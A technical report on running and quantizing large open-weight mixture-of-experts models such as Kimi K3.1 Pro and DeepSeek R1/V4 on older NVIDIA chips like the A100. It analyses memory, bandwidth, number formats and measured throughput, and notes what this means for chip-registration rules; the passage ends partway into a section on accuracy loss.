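# Running and Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Frontier Models on Older AI Chips

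## What it takes to run a large model, and which chips count as legacy

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, other people can download to run the model on their own computers. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. A large language model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access to the output. Other developers publish the weights as files. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, put the weights of its strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the file-hosting site Hugging Face on 4 November 2026. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. A firm that sells access to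 it and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to a person who runs the model in private, and Moonshot has no technical means of recalling a copy once someone has downloaded it.

Hardware is then the main practical limit on what someone with a copy of the model can do. Several proposals for governing AI, such as chip registers and location checks built into the chip, apply to new chips as they are sold. How well such rules can limit misuse or large-scale deployment therefore depends partly on whether chips already in circulation can run and modify the best published models.

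Running a model takes far less computation than training it. The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* reports that Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) and uses 32 billion parameters for each token. A common estimate for training is 6 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) per parameter used per token, which gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The A100, a data-centre chip NVIDIA released in 2020, performs at most 312 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to NVIDIA's datasheet (2021), so one A100 at full speed would need about 300 years to train Kimi K2.

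Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter used. Generating a million tokens with Kimi K2, enough text for several novels, therefore takes 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, while training it took more than forty million times as much. An A100 at peak speed could do the arithmetic for those million tokens in three and a half minutes, but memory limits make it slower in practice.

Training and running a model also differ in how much the chips must communicate. To finish training within months, a developer has to connect thousands of chips in one cluster so that they can keep exchanging updates to the weights. Once the model is finished, each copy can run without any connection to the machines running other copies.

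### Memory, bandwidth and arithmetic

Three properties of the hardware decide whether someone can run a given model and how fast. The first is memory capacity. The weights have to sit in memory that the chip can reach quickly, and the space they take up is

memory for weights = total parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter takes 2 bytes when stored in 16 bits, 1 byte in 8 bits and half a byte in 4 bits. Quantization saves space by storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives a size of about 5.6 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure is the realistic one, because the model card of Kimi K3, on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, describes 4-bit weights that Moonshot already used in the later stages of training. A user therefore loses nothing by storing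 them that way. Memory must also hold the KV cache, the stored attention data for all earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text.

Nearly all large open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which each token uses only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, 92 of which contain 896 experts each. In each of those 92 layers, a small routing component picks 16 experts for each token, and 2 shared experts run for every token. The model has 2.8 trillion total parameters, of which 104 billion are active, meaning they are used for any one token.

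From those two counts, we can work out how many of K3's parameters every token uses and how many belong to the experts. Let *S* be the number of parameters that every token uses, and *E* the number in one expert, summed over all the layers. Then *S* + 16*E* = 104 billion and *S* + 896*E* = 2,800 billion. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *E* ≈ 3.1 billion, and so *S* ≈ 55 billion. A little over half of the parameters K3 uses for a token are therefore the same every time, and the other 49 billion are chosen from about 2,745 billion. That choice changes from token to token and from layer to layer, so an operator cannot know in advance which experts to leave out and has to keep all of them available.

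The second property, memory bandwidth, is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory in a second. It matters because of how a model writes. It produces its answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, and this phase is called decode. For every token the chip has to read all the active weights from memory again. It cannot keep them closer to its arithmetic units: NVIDIA gives the A100's largest on-chip cache as 40 megabytes, and the active weights of K3 fill 52 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits. Bandwidth therefore sets a ceiling for a single user:

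tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

With memory bandwidth of 2 TB a second, roughly what one A100 offers, K3 could generate at most 38 tokens a second. A dense model of the same total size uses every parameter for every token, so it would have to read 1,400 GB per token and could generate fewer than 1.5 tokens a second. This is why an MoE model suits a machine with plenty of memory but modest memory bandwidth.

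Real systems can run far below the ceiling. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, a post from the developers of the serving program SGLang, reports 199 tokens a second for one user of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model of 1.6 trillion parameters, on eight of NVIDIA's much newer B200 chips. The team used speculative decoding, in which a small helper drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Each pass produced about 2.5 tokens, so the model made about 80 passes a second. Eight B200s can together read 64 TB a second, or 800 GB in the time of one pass. That is roughly the entire model at 4 bits, and an MoE model needs only a small part of its weights for so few tokens, so most of the time must have gone to something other than reading weights. LMSYS describes one likely cause. With a single user, the chip runs many very short tasks, and the overhead of launching them starts to dominate.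 The formula is therefore best used to rule out speeds a chip cannot reach and to compare chips roughly.

Arithmetic is the third property:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight. Attention over a long text adds more. K3 needs about 208 billion FLOP per token, so one A100 could produce 1,500 tokens a second if arithmetic were the only limit, but its memory bandwidth limits it to 39. During decode for one user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 97% of the time, and a chip with faster ones would generate that user's tokens almost no faster.

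The chip can use its idle units in two situations. The first is prefill, when the model reads the prompt before it starts to answer. All the prompt's tokens are known from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel and use each weight it reads for thousands of tokens at once. Speed is then limited by arithmetic rather than bandwidth. The second is batching, when an operator serves many users together and each read of the weights adds one token to every user's answer.

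As more users are batched together, the number of parameters read per token falls more slowly in an MoE model than in a dense one, because different users' tokens are routed to different experts. Suppose 32 people use K3 at once and the router spreads their tokens evenly and at random. On average, their tokens will use about 44% of the experts in each layer. Each step then reads about 1,260 billion parameters to produce 32 tokens, twelve times what a single user needs for one. The reading per token falls from 104 billion parameters to 39 billion, whereas in a dense model it would fall to one thirty-second of the single-user figure.

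For K3 on an A100, arithmetic becomes the limit only when a batch includes thousands of users. At 16 bits, an A100 can perform about 150 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it must use each weight for about 150 tokens per read to keep its arithmetic units busy. Each of K3's experts receives one token in 56, so the batch would need more than 8,000 users. Storing the weights in 4 bits cuts this to about a quarter, or some 2,000 users. Only large commercial services work at that scale and benefit from the faster arithmetic of new chips. One person or a small group running a single copy is still limited by memory and bandwidth.

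### The open-weight models of late 2026

The table lists recent open-weight models, with Kimi K2 for comparison. The last column applies the memory formula at 4 bits per parameter.

| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | 1,400 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 500 GB |
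| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB |

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 family in April 2026 in two sizes. According to LMSYS, Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and Flash has 284 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 800 GB and 142 GB respectively, so Flash would barely fit on two 80 GB A100s.

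Which of these models leads depends a good deal on who ran the test. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral called its own Large 4 the strongest open model for agentic coding, with 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks in a command-line terminal. Another open model, GLM-5.3, had 40%. A week later Moonshot published a table that put its own K3.1 Pro at 65.7% on the same benchmark, less than a point behind Anthropic's closed model, Claude Opus 5.5.

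K3.1 Pro is close to the frontier on some tasks but does less well on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on whether real users confirm that a task is done, complain, or have to correct the model. IT之家 reports that the model ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions.

Moonshot's largest model also grew quickly in the year between K2 and K3, by a factor of 2.8 in total parameters and a little over 3 in active parameters. An owner of old chips would have needed almost three times the memory to move from K2 to K3.

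### A worked example

Mistral Large 4 needs 1,000 GB of memory for its weights at 8 bits per parameter, or 500 GB at 4 bits. Stanciuc mentions a quantized version that runs on four B200s. Together they have 720 GB, which is too little for the 8-bit version but leaves ample room for the 4-bit version. Could a server from 2020 or 2021 also hold the 4-bit version?

A standard server with eight 80 GB A100s has 640 GB of memory, enough to hold the weights and leave 140 GB for the KV cache and working space. For each token, the server has to read 26 GB of weights (52 billion × ½ byte). If each chip holds a few of the model's layers and the chips work one at a time, the server reads at the speed of a single chip, 2,039 GB a second, which limits it to 78 tokens a second. The operator can instead use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across all eight chips so that they read at once. This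 raises the ceiling to about 630 tokens a second, though exchanging partial results reduces the actual speed. Even a tenth of that ceiling is faster than most people read.

Arithmetic hardly limits decode speed. At 104 billion FLOP per token, generating 630 tokens a second would use less than 3% of the eight chips' compute capacity. But processing a 30,000-token prompt requires about 3.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which would take about 1.25 seconds at the server's theoretical peak and probably several seconds in practice.

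The four B200s can generate at most about 1,230 tokens a second for a single user, roughly twice the limit of the old server's eight A100s. Together they can draw up to 4,000 watts, compared with 3,200 for the A100s. Doubling the speed is a modest advantage for chips two generations newer, but this comparison doesn't account for the A100's lack of circuits for multiplying 4-bit or 8-bit floating-point numbers. Software must expand weights in those formats to 16 bits before the A100 can use them.

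With the 32 GB version of the V100, the A100's predecessor, Mistral Large 4 would need sixteen chips, leaving only 12 GB for everything else. In practice an operator would want more chips, which means linking several servers.

### Five generations of chips

The next table lists five NVIDIA chips. A native format is a number format that the chip's arithmetic units multiply directly. FP stands for floating point and INT for integer, and the number after each is the number of bits. BF16 and TF32 are floating-point variants that NVIDIA's chips support from the A100 onward.

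| Chip | Year announced | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Native formats for AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P40 | 2016 | 24 GB | 346 GB/s | FP32, INT8 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 or 32 GB | 900 GB/s (V100S: 1,134) | FP16, FP32 |
| A100 | 2020 | 40 or 80 GB | 1,555 or 2,039 GB/s | TF32, BF16, FP16, INT8, INT4 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s (PCIe card: 2,000) | TF32, BF16, FP16, FP8, INT8 |
| B200 | 2024 | 180 GB | about 8,000 GB/s | TF32, BF16, FP16, FP8, FP6, FP4, INT8 |

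The memory and bandwidth figures come from NVIDIA. The P40's are from *New Pascal GPUs Accelerate Inference in the Data Center*, and those for the V100 (NVIDIA, 2019), A100 and H100 are from their datasheets. For the B200, NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives 180 GB per chip, and the bandwidth of 8 TB a second is one eighth of the 64 TB a second that NVIDIA advertises for an eight-chip server. Lenovo Press lists 7.7 TB a second for the same chip, a difference too small to affect anything here. NVIDIA's V100 datasheet doesn't specify the number format of its "tensor performance", so the FP16 in the table follows HMC Tech's *NVIDIA V100 Specs*, a hardware database.

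From the A100 to the B200, peak 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold, memory bandwidth about fourfold, and memory capacity a little more than twofold. If the B200 can use FP4, its arithmetic is nearly thirty times as fast as the A100's in 16 bits. Chip makers tend to advertise arithmetic speed, which is the right measure for training or for a service with thousands of users. Running one copy of a large MoE model depends first on memory capacity and second on bandwidth, and older chips are much less far behind in both.

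The H100 has the same 80 GB of memory as the larger A100, so a model that does not fit on eight of those A100s does not fit on eight H100s either. Memory bandwidth rose by 64% in the SXM version, which plugs into a special server board. The PCIe card version reads 2 TB a second, according to NVIDIA's datasheet, which is no faster than the 80 GB A100. For a single user with weights stored in the same number of bits, that card has the same maximum speed as a chip two years older, although its peak 16-bit arithmetic is more than twice as fast.

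The drawbacks are greater for cards below the A100. A P40 reads its memory at about a sixth of the A100's speed. Holding Mistral Large 4 would take twenty-one P40s, each drawing up to 250 watts, so an operator would spend less on cards but more on power and wiring.

### Two meanings of "legacy"

People who write about old AI hardware use "legacy" in two senses, which cover only partly overlapping sets of chips.

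One meaning of "legacy" is old. The P40 and the V100 are old designs, and the A100 is becoming one. These chips have less memory and bandwidth than current ones, lack the newest number formats, and eventually lose software support. "Older-generation" is a clearer term for this meaning. The limitations are engineering problems, and whether an older-generation chip is still good enough depends on the model and how long the user is willing to wait.

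In the other sense, a legacy accelerator is an AI chip that shipped before any duty existed to register it or verify its location, regardless of its performance. Millions of H100s fall into this group, although they multiply FP8 numbers natively and are still ordinary working equipment in data centres in 2026. Every B200 that a buyer received before such a duty took effect would also count as legacy, unless lawmakers extended the duty to chips already sold and found a way to reach their owners.

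A rule for new chips would therefore leave out two groups of hardware even if everybody obeyed it. The first is old servers and second-hand cards, whose owners have to work around real technical limits. The second is recent chips that have no such limits but predate the rule, and this group grows with every delivery until the rule comes into force. The argument that old chips are too weak to matter, even if it is right about the V100, does not apply to the second group. It is safer to assume that recent chips can do what older ones can. An operator can do anything with eight H100s at least as well as with eight A100s, because the H100s have the same amount of memory and equal or better bandwidth.

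## DeepSeek models on A100s, which have no FP8 or FP4 arithmetic

DeepSeek released R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, in January 2025 with its weights in FP8. V4 followed in April 2026 with its expert weights in FP4. The A100 cannot multiply numbers in either format, so the weights must be converted first.

The A100 has fast low-precision arithmetic, but only for integers. Chen's *低精度推理*, a set of lecture slides from Tsinghua University, lists the chip's peak speed as 624 trillion operations a second in INT8 and 1,248 trillion in INT4, two and four times its 16-bit speed, and gives no speed for FP8 or FP4. An INT8 number is a whole number from −128 to 127, while an FP8 number divides its 8 bits among a sign, an exponent and a fraction, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Both take up one byte, but a circuit built for one format would produce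 wrong results if given the other.

An operator can work around the missing FP8 and FP4 arithmetic in two ways. One is to convert the whole calculation to integers, as a team at the Chinese delivery company Meituan did with R1. The other is to keep the weights small in memory and expand each one to 16 bits just before multiplying, as people have done to run the smaller V4 model on A100-class chips.

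### How many A100s R1 needs

In BF16, R1's weights take up 671 billion × 2 bytes, or about 1,342 GB. Seventeen 80 GB A100s would hold them with almost no memory to spare. Tensor parallelism also works best when the number of chips divides the model's 128 attention heads evenly, so an operator who splits every layer across all the chips would use 32 A100s, in four servers of eight.

In INT8 the weights take up 671 GB, 31 GB more than one server with eight A100s can hold, so the model needs two servers. That leaves about 600 GB across the sixteen chips for the KV cache and working space.

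At 4 bits, the weights take up 336 GB. Quantized files also contain scale factors and usually keep some sensitive layers at higher precision, so real files are between about 340 and 380 GB. They fit on eight A100s with at least 260 GB to spare. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen et al.) reports that 4-bit versions of the DeepSeek models of that generation lose little performance compared with FP8. It also presents a 3-bit version for a single A100 machine.

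### From FP8 to INT8, step by step

Meituan's search and recommendation team started by expanding R1's FP8 weights to BF16. This step loses almost nothing, because BF16 has a wider range and more fraction bits than FP8. The team then converted the BF16 weights to INT8 with a scale factor, which Meituan's *DeepSeek-R1-Channel-INT8*, the model card for one of the two versions it published, defines as the largest value in a group of weights divided by the largest INT8 value:

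*s* = max |*w*| ÷ 127

Each weight *w* becomes the whole number *q* = round(*w* ÷ *s*), and the product *s* × *q* recovers the weight approximately. If the largest weight in a group is 0.254, the scale factor *s* is 0.002. A weight of 0.1 then becomes exactly 50, and a weight of 0.0131 becomes 7, which converts back to 0.014.

A single large weight makes this much less precise. If the same group also contained a weight of 2.54, the scale factor would be ten times as large. The weight of 0.0131 would then be stored as 1, which represents 0.02, an error of about 50%. Precision therefore depends on which weights share a scale factor, and Meituan tried two arrangements.

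Channel-wise quantization gives each column of a weight matrix its own scale factor, while block-wise quantization gives one to each block of 128 by 128 weights. Meituan's *INT8 Quantization and Inference Optimization of DeepSeek R1 Model* describes the block-wise version as a way to limit error, and the channel-wise version as faster but more sensitive to outliers. In the channel-wise version, an outlier reduces precision across its whole column, whereas in the block-wise version it affects only the 128 entries of each column that fall in its block.

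Each multiplication combines weights with activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. The A100's INT8 circuits need both in INT8. Meituan could convert the weights once and publish the result because they don't change during use. Activations differ for every token, so the serving software has to compute their scale factors while the model is running. The documentation for SGLang, the serving program Meituan used, calls this per-token dynamic quantization.

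With *x* for the activations, one output of a layer in the channel-wise version is then

output ≈ *s*ₓ × *s*_w × Σ (*q*ₓ × *q*_w)

The chip multiplies and adds whole numbers, keeps the running total in 32 bits to avoid overflow, and rescales once at the end. Rescaling once is enough because both scale factors stay the same throughout the sum.

In the block-wise version, the weight's scale factor changes after every 128 terms, so the chip has to rescale each partial sum before adding it to the total. For an input 7,168 numbers wide, the width of R1's main layers, the block-wise version needs 56 rescalings and the channel-wise version needs one. The rescaling runs on the chip's general-purpose circuits, which are much slower than its matrix-multiplication circuits.

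### What Meituan measured

Meituan compared the BF16 model on 32 A100s with two INT8 copies on 16 A100s each, so every version used 32 chips in total. The block-wise results come from Meituan's *DeepSeek-R1-Block-INT8*. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Version of R1 | A100s | Output tokens a second | Tokens a second per A100 | GSM8K | MMLU |
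|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 32 (one copy) | 3,342 | 104 | 95.5 | 87.1 |
| INT8, block-wise | 32 (two copies) | 4,450 | 139 | 95.8 | 87.1 |
| INT8, channel-wise | 32 (two copies) | 5,036 | 157 | 95.6 | 87.2 |

Compared with BF16, block-wise INT8 was 33% faster and channel-wise INT8 was about 50% faster. Accuracy scores did not fall. The small improvements are probably due to chance, since the largest, 0.3 points on GSM8K, is about four of the test's 1,319 problems.

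Meituan labels the load "qps=128", meaning 128 queries a second. The servers cannot have answered queries at that rate, because 3,342 tokens a second would leave only 26 tokens for each answer, far too few for a reasoning model. More likely, the test program sent queries at that rate and they waited in a queue. The figures were therefore measured on busy servers and do not show how fast one user would see an answer appear.

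In theory INT8 could have doubled the speed, since it halves the bytes the chip reads for the weights and doubles the peak arithmetic speed. Each copy of the model also spans two servers instead of four, which reduces traffic over the slower connections between servers. Meituan's 50% gain suggests that much of the time went to work the conversion did not speed up, such as attention and the remaining traffic between chips.

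The absolute figures are a poor guide to an A100's maximum throughput. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 13,386 output tokens a second for each Blackwell chip running DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, 4.8 times the SGLang developers' result on the H100. That puts the H100 at about 2,800 tokens a second, nearly eighteen times what Meituan got from an A100. The H100 has about three times the 8-bit arithmetic throughput of an A100 and 1.6 times the memory bandwidth, so the chip explains only a small part of that gap. LMSYS used separate machines for prefill and decode, and spread the experts over many chips so that it could serve much larger batches.

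Meituan published both sets of weights under a permissive licence, so other operators could use them without repeating its work. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud business, recommends the channel-wise weights in its guide to running DeepSeek.

### Weight-only quantization and DeepSeek-V4-Flash

V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, uses about 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token. Each layer has 256 experts and uses six of them for each token. If *S* is the number of shared parameters and *E* is the number in one expert, the calculation used for Kimi K3 in the previous section becomes *S* + 6*E* = 13 billion and *S* + 256*E* = 284 billion. This gives *E* ≈ 1.1 billion and *S* ≈ 6.5 billion. About 98% of the parameters are therefore in the experts, which DeepSeek published in the 4-bit MXFP4 format.

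A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. In MXFP4 these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Every group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale factor, which is always a power of two. The scale factors bring the average to 4.25 bits per weight.

An A100 can use these weights through weight-only quantization. The chip reads a group of packed 4-bit weights and their scale factor from memory. It looks up each weight's value, applies the scale factor and writes the result in BF16 to its registers, the small stores next to its arithmetic circuits. Those circuits then multiply it by a 16-bit activation. The expanded weight never goes back to main memory, so the model needs only the memory and memory traffic of a 4-bit model, while the arithmetic runs at 16-bit speed. BF16 can represent every MXFP4 value exactly, so the expansion adds no rounding error to the weights.

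The A100's INT4 circuits do not help much because they need both the weights and the activations in 4 bits, and rounding the activations to 4 bits usually damages the output too much. Chen's slides show that NVIDIA left INT4 out of the H100 and the B200.

Weight-only quantization is also the normal way to run V4-Flash on some newer chips. NVIDIA's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, has circuits for FP8 but not FP4. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a recipe for running the model, uses a weight-only program called Marlin on the H200 for the experts, which hold nearly all of the model's parameters.

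The remaining parts take more work on an A100. DeepSeek published the non-expert weights in FP8. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the paper describing the models, the KV cache is also mostly in FP8, and the indexer, which selects the earlier tokens to attend to, computes in FP4. Anyone converting the model has to find a substitute for each of these and supply the code to run it, because among NVIDIA chips, LMSYS's launch-day software for V4 supported only Hopper (the H100's generation) and later.

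### Conversions for A100s and 24 GB cards

*DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-A100*, published by the developer yobo2u, is a version for eight 80 GB A100s or A800s. NVIDIA made the A800, an A100 with slower links between chips, for the Chinese market. This version of the model keeps the experts in MXFP4 and expands everything else to BF16. The files total about 173 GB, or about 22 GB per chip. By the estimate above, the experts account for about 147 GB and the shared weights for 13 GB. Most of the rest is probably the layers that draft tokens for speculative decoding.

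On eight A800s, yobo2u measured about 217 tokens a second for one user and about 1,232 in total for sixteen. The test covered prompts from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and all 900 requests finished without an error or a timeout. Memory use peaked at about 52 GB per chip.

Each pass through the model produced about four tokens, so the eight chips made about 54 passes a second. Even if every pass had read the whole 173 GB, the chips would have read only 9.4 TB a second, and eight A800s can read about 16 TB a second. So neither memory bandwidth nor the lack of FP4 circuits limited the speed. As with the B200s in the previous section, most of the time probably went to launching many small tasks and passing results between chips.

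LMSYS measured 266 tokens a second for one user of the April version of V4-Flash on four H200s, only 1.2 times the speed yobo2u got on eight A800s. The H200s have slightly more total bandwidth and made about 106 passes a second, twice as many as the A800s, but LMSYS's drafting method produced 2.5 tokens per pass, compared with four for yobo2u. The number of accepted drafts varies with the text. On short prompts yobo2u got about three tokens per pass, so the A800s' relative speed would be lower there.

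The model card for yobo2u's version gives no accuracy scores. The weights should have lost almost no precision, since the experts are unchanged and BF16 is more precise than the FP8 it replaces. But the version depends on a modified copy of SGLang, and a bug in that code could corrupt the answers without causing any requests to fail.

For smaller cards, the company AppMana converted the experts from MXFP4 to INT4, also in groups of 32, and the FP8 layers to INT8. The converted model takes up about 157 GiB, or 169 GB. In this version, the activations and arithmetic are still 16-bit, so the integer formats only save memory.

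Converting FP4 to INT4 can lose information even though both have 4 bits, because INT4 values are evenly spaced and FP4 values are not. If the converter maps the largest FP4 value, 6, to the largest INT4 value, 7, then 0.5 and 1 both become 1. Choosing the scale factor more carefully can reduce the damage. In return for this possible loss, AppMana's version stores the shared weights, which the chip reads for every token, in half the space that yobo2u's needs. By the estimate above, the chip reads about 10 GB per token with AppMana's version, compared with 16 to 17 GB with yobo2u's.

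AppMana's account of its testing has changed. In May 2026, the company wrote in *DeepSeek V4 Flash dsv4_int INT4/INT8* (2026) that only a two-layer excerpt of the 43-layer model had run, that the full version still had to pass a loading test, and that nobody had checked its quality. By the end of July, it described the same version as "validated and benchmarked" and said that it serves a context of a million tokens on twelve 24 GB Ampere cards. Ampere is NVIDIA's name for the A100's generation, which also includes gaming cards such as the RTX 3090. The twelve cards have 288 GB of memory in total, which leaves almost 120 GB after the weights for the KV cache and everything else.

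AppMana makes that newer statement in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash NVFP4 + FP8, with DSpark MTP stages*, the model card for a related version, but gives no scores to support it. The related version loads on a small Blackwell machine, passes AppMana's tests of the individual programs and writes fluent answers, but it gets arithmetic and facts wrong, so passing those checks doesn't show that a conversion is accurate. AppMana suspects the quantization, because the INT4 version generates correct answers on the same hardware through the same attention code. yobo2u's and AppMana's conversions are good evidence that V4-Flash runs on these cards, but without published accuracy results they are weaker evidence that its answers are as good as the original's.

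### Testing 8-bit against 16-bit activations

Weight-only quantization does not use the faster 8-bit circuits that some chips have. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-W4A8-FP8*, endnai tested how much this matters on two H200s. The test compared two versions with identical INT4 expert weights. One multiplied them by 16-bit activations and the other by FP8 activations, for which the H200's peak speed is twice as high. The developer expected FP8 activations to make prefill 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

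For a prompt of about 24,000 tokens, the first token appeared after 1,691 milliseconds with 16-bit activations and after 1,658 with 8-bit ones. The 2% difference was within normal variation between runs.

The explanation on endnai's model card that better fits its figures is that most of the arithmetic in prefill belongs to attention and the indexer, which were the same in both versions. Multiplying by the active experts for 24,000 tokens would take the two H200s about 160 milliseconds at their 16-bit peak, or a tenth of the total, so doubling the speed of that part would save little. Another explanation on the card is that the chips spend their time reading expert weights from memory, so faster multiplication cannot help. That does not fit well, because each additional 8,000 tokens of prompt took 547 milliseconds, while two H200s can read the model's entire 159 GB in about 17 milliseconds.

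The test applies only partly to the A100. It suggests that calculating the experts in 16 bits has little downside. But the H200 ran V4-Flash's attention layers with FP8 weights in both versions, and the A100 has no FP8 circuits for those layers.

The result may also depend on the model and the chip. AMD engineers working with the larger Kimi K2.5 on their company's MI325X chip thought the slowdown from 16-bit activations was worth removing, so they re-quantized the model to use 8-bit activations.

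### The cost in prefill and in decode

R1 is the clearest example of the effect of the missing formats, because it can run on A100s in three ways. The table applies the bandwidth and arithmetic formulas from the previous section to R1's 37 billion active parameters. The estimates assume tensor parallelism across all the chips and leave out attention and communication, so real systems are slower. The last row shows eight H200s, which multiply R1's FP8 weights natively.

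| Format and chips | Weights | Read per token | Highest decode speed for one user | Shortest prefill, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 on 32 A100s | 1,342 GB | 74 GB | 880 tokens/s | 0.22 s |
| INT8 on 16 A100s | 671 GB | 37 GB | 880 tokens/s | 0.22 s |
| 4-bit weight-only on 8 A100s | about 340 GB | 18.5 GB | 880 tokens/s | 0.89 s |
| FP8 on 8 H200s | 671 GB | 37 GB | 1,040 tokens/s | 0.14 s |

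The lack of native FP8 or FP4 arithmetic barely slows decode by itself. Decode speed depends on how many bytes the chip reads, and an A100 can read weights in 4-bit form even though it can't multiply them in that form. Halving the number of bits per weight therefore lets the operator halve the number of chips while keeping the same maximum speed for one user.

Switching from BF16 to INT8 halves the number of A100s needed without slowing prefill, because each chip calculates twice as fast in INT8. Switching from INT8 to 4-bit weights halves the number again, but the arithmetic returns to 16 bits, so prefill takes four times as long. Eight H200s are more than six times as fast in prefill as eight A100s with 4-bit weights. The H200's faster 16-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of 3.2, and its FP8 format accounts for only the remaining factor of two.

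*Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (LMSYS, 2026) compares the larger V4 model's speed on two NVIDIA chips with an even wider gap in arithmetic, the H20 and the B300. The H20, made for the Chinese market, has good memory but weak arithmetic. Its FP8 peak of 296 trillion operations a second is slightly below what an A100 reaches in 16 bits, and it has no FP4 circuits. The B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak arithmetic and 1.67 times its bandwidth. For a single user, the B300 generated 384 tokens a second, only 1.42 times the 271 generated by a server of eight H20s. An A100 has less than half the H20's bandwidth and would not come as close, but the result confirms that decode for one user depends little on arithmetic.

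Prefill on the H20s was slower than on the newest chips but still usable. LMSYS split the model across 32 chips in four servers, which took 43.7 seconds to process a million-token prompt.

Native formats help a large service more, because its batches are big enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy during decode as well. When LMSYS tested V3 and R1 on Blackwell chips, moving matrix multiplication from FP8 to FP4 and attention from BF16 to FP8 raised input speed by 42% and output speed by 47%. Part of that gain came from smaller weights and a smaller KV cache, which do not require native arithmetic.

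An A100 owner who mainly processes long prompts could use the INT8 circuits for V4-Flash as well. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, from the software company Alauda, describes an INT8 version of about 280 GB that the company runs on sixteen of Huawei's Ascend 910B3 chips. It would fit on eight A100s, though the owner would need different software to run it. Integer arithmetic is not always faster. *Qwen3.8-27B · INT8 W8A16 · BF16 MTP*, a model card for a much smaller model on two 24 GB Ampere GPUs, recommends 16-bit activations as the default. Its maker notes that 8-bit activations can speed up prefill but may slow down decode when there are few users.

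Operators can also avoid much of the prefill. When several requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or the earlier steps of an agent's work, the server can keep that text's KV cache and reuse it. In a day of real traffic from agents and document searches, endnai found that V4-Flash could skip about 55% of its prefill. That saving does not depend on the number format, and it matters most on a chip where prefill is slow.

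## How much accuracy low-bit weights lose

Storing DeepSeek R1's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 cuts the number of A100s it needs from 32 to eight, and 2 bits would halve the memory again. Published tests mostly agree that models lose almost no accuracy at 8 bits and little at 4 bits. Below 4 bits, the loss depends heavily on the quantization method and the task.

### Where the error comes from

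A number with *b* bits can take 2ᵇ different values. Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, give the usual formula for the gap between neighbouring values when the gaps are all equal:

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2ᵇ − 1)

Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step. For a group of weights between −0.3 and 0.3, half a step is about 0.001 at 8 bits, 0.02 at 4 bits, 0.04 at 3 bits and 0.1 at 2 bits. Most weights in such a group are probably within 0.1 of zero, so at 2 bits the error can be larger than the weight.

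Outliers make the step larger for every other weight in the group, as in the INT8 example in the previous section. Activations have outliers too. *CodeQuant* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes very large activations that MoE models pass from layer to layer. One remedy is to multiply the activations by a rotation matrix and the weights by its inverse, which keeps the product the same but spreads the large values over many smaller ones. Activation outliers are not a problem for an A100 running weight-only quantization, because its activations stay in 16 bits.

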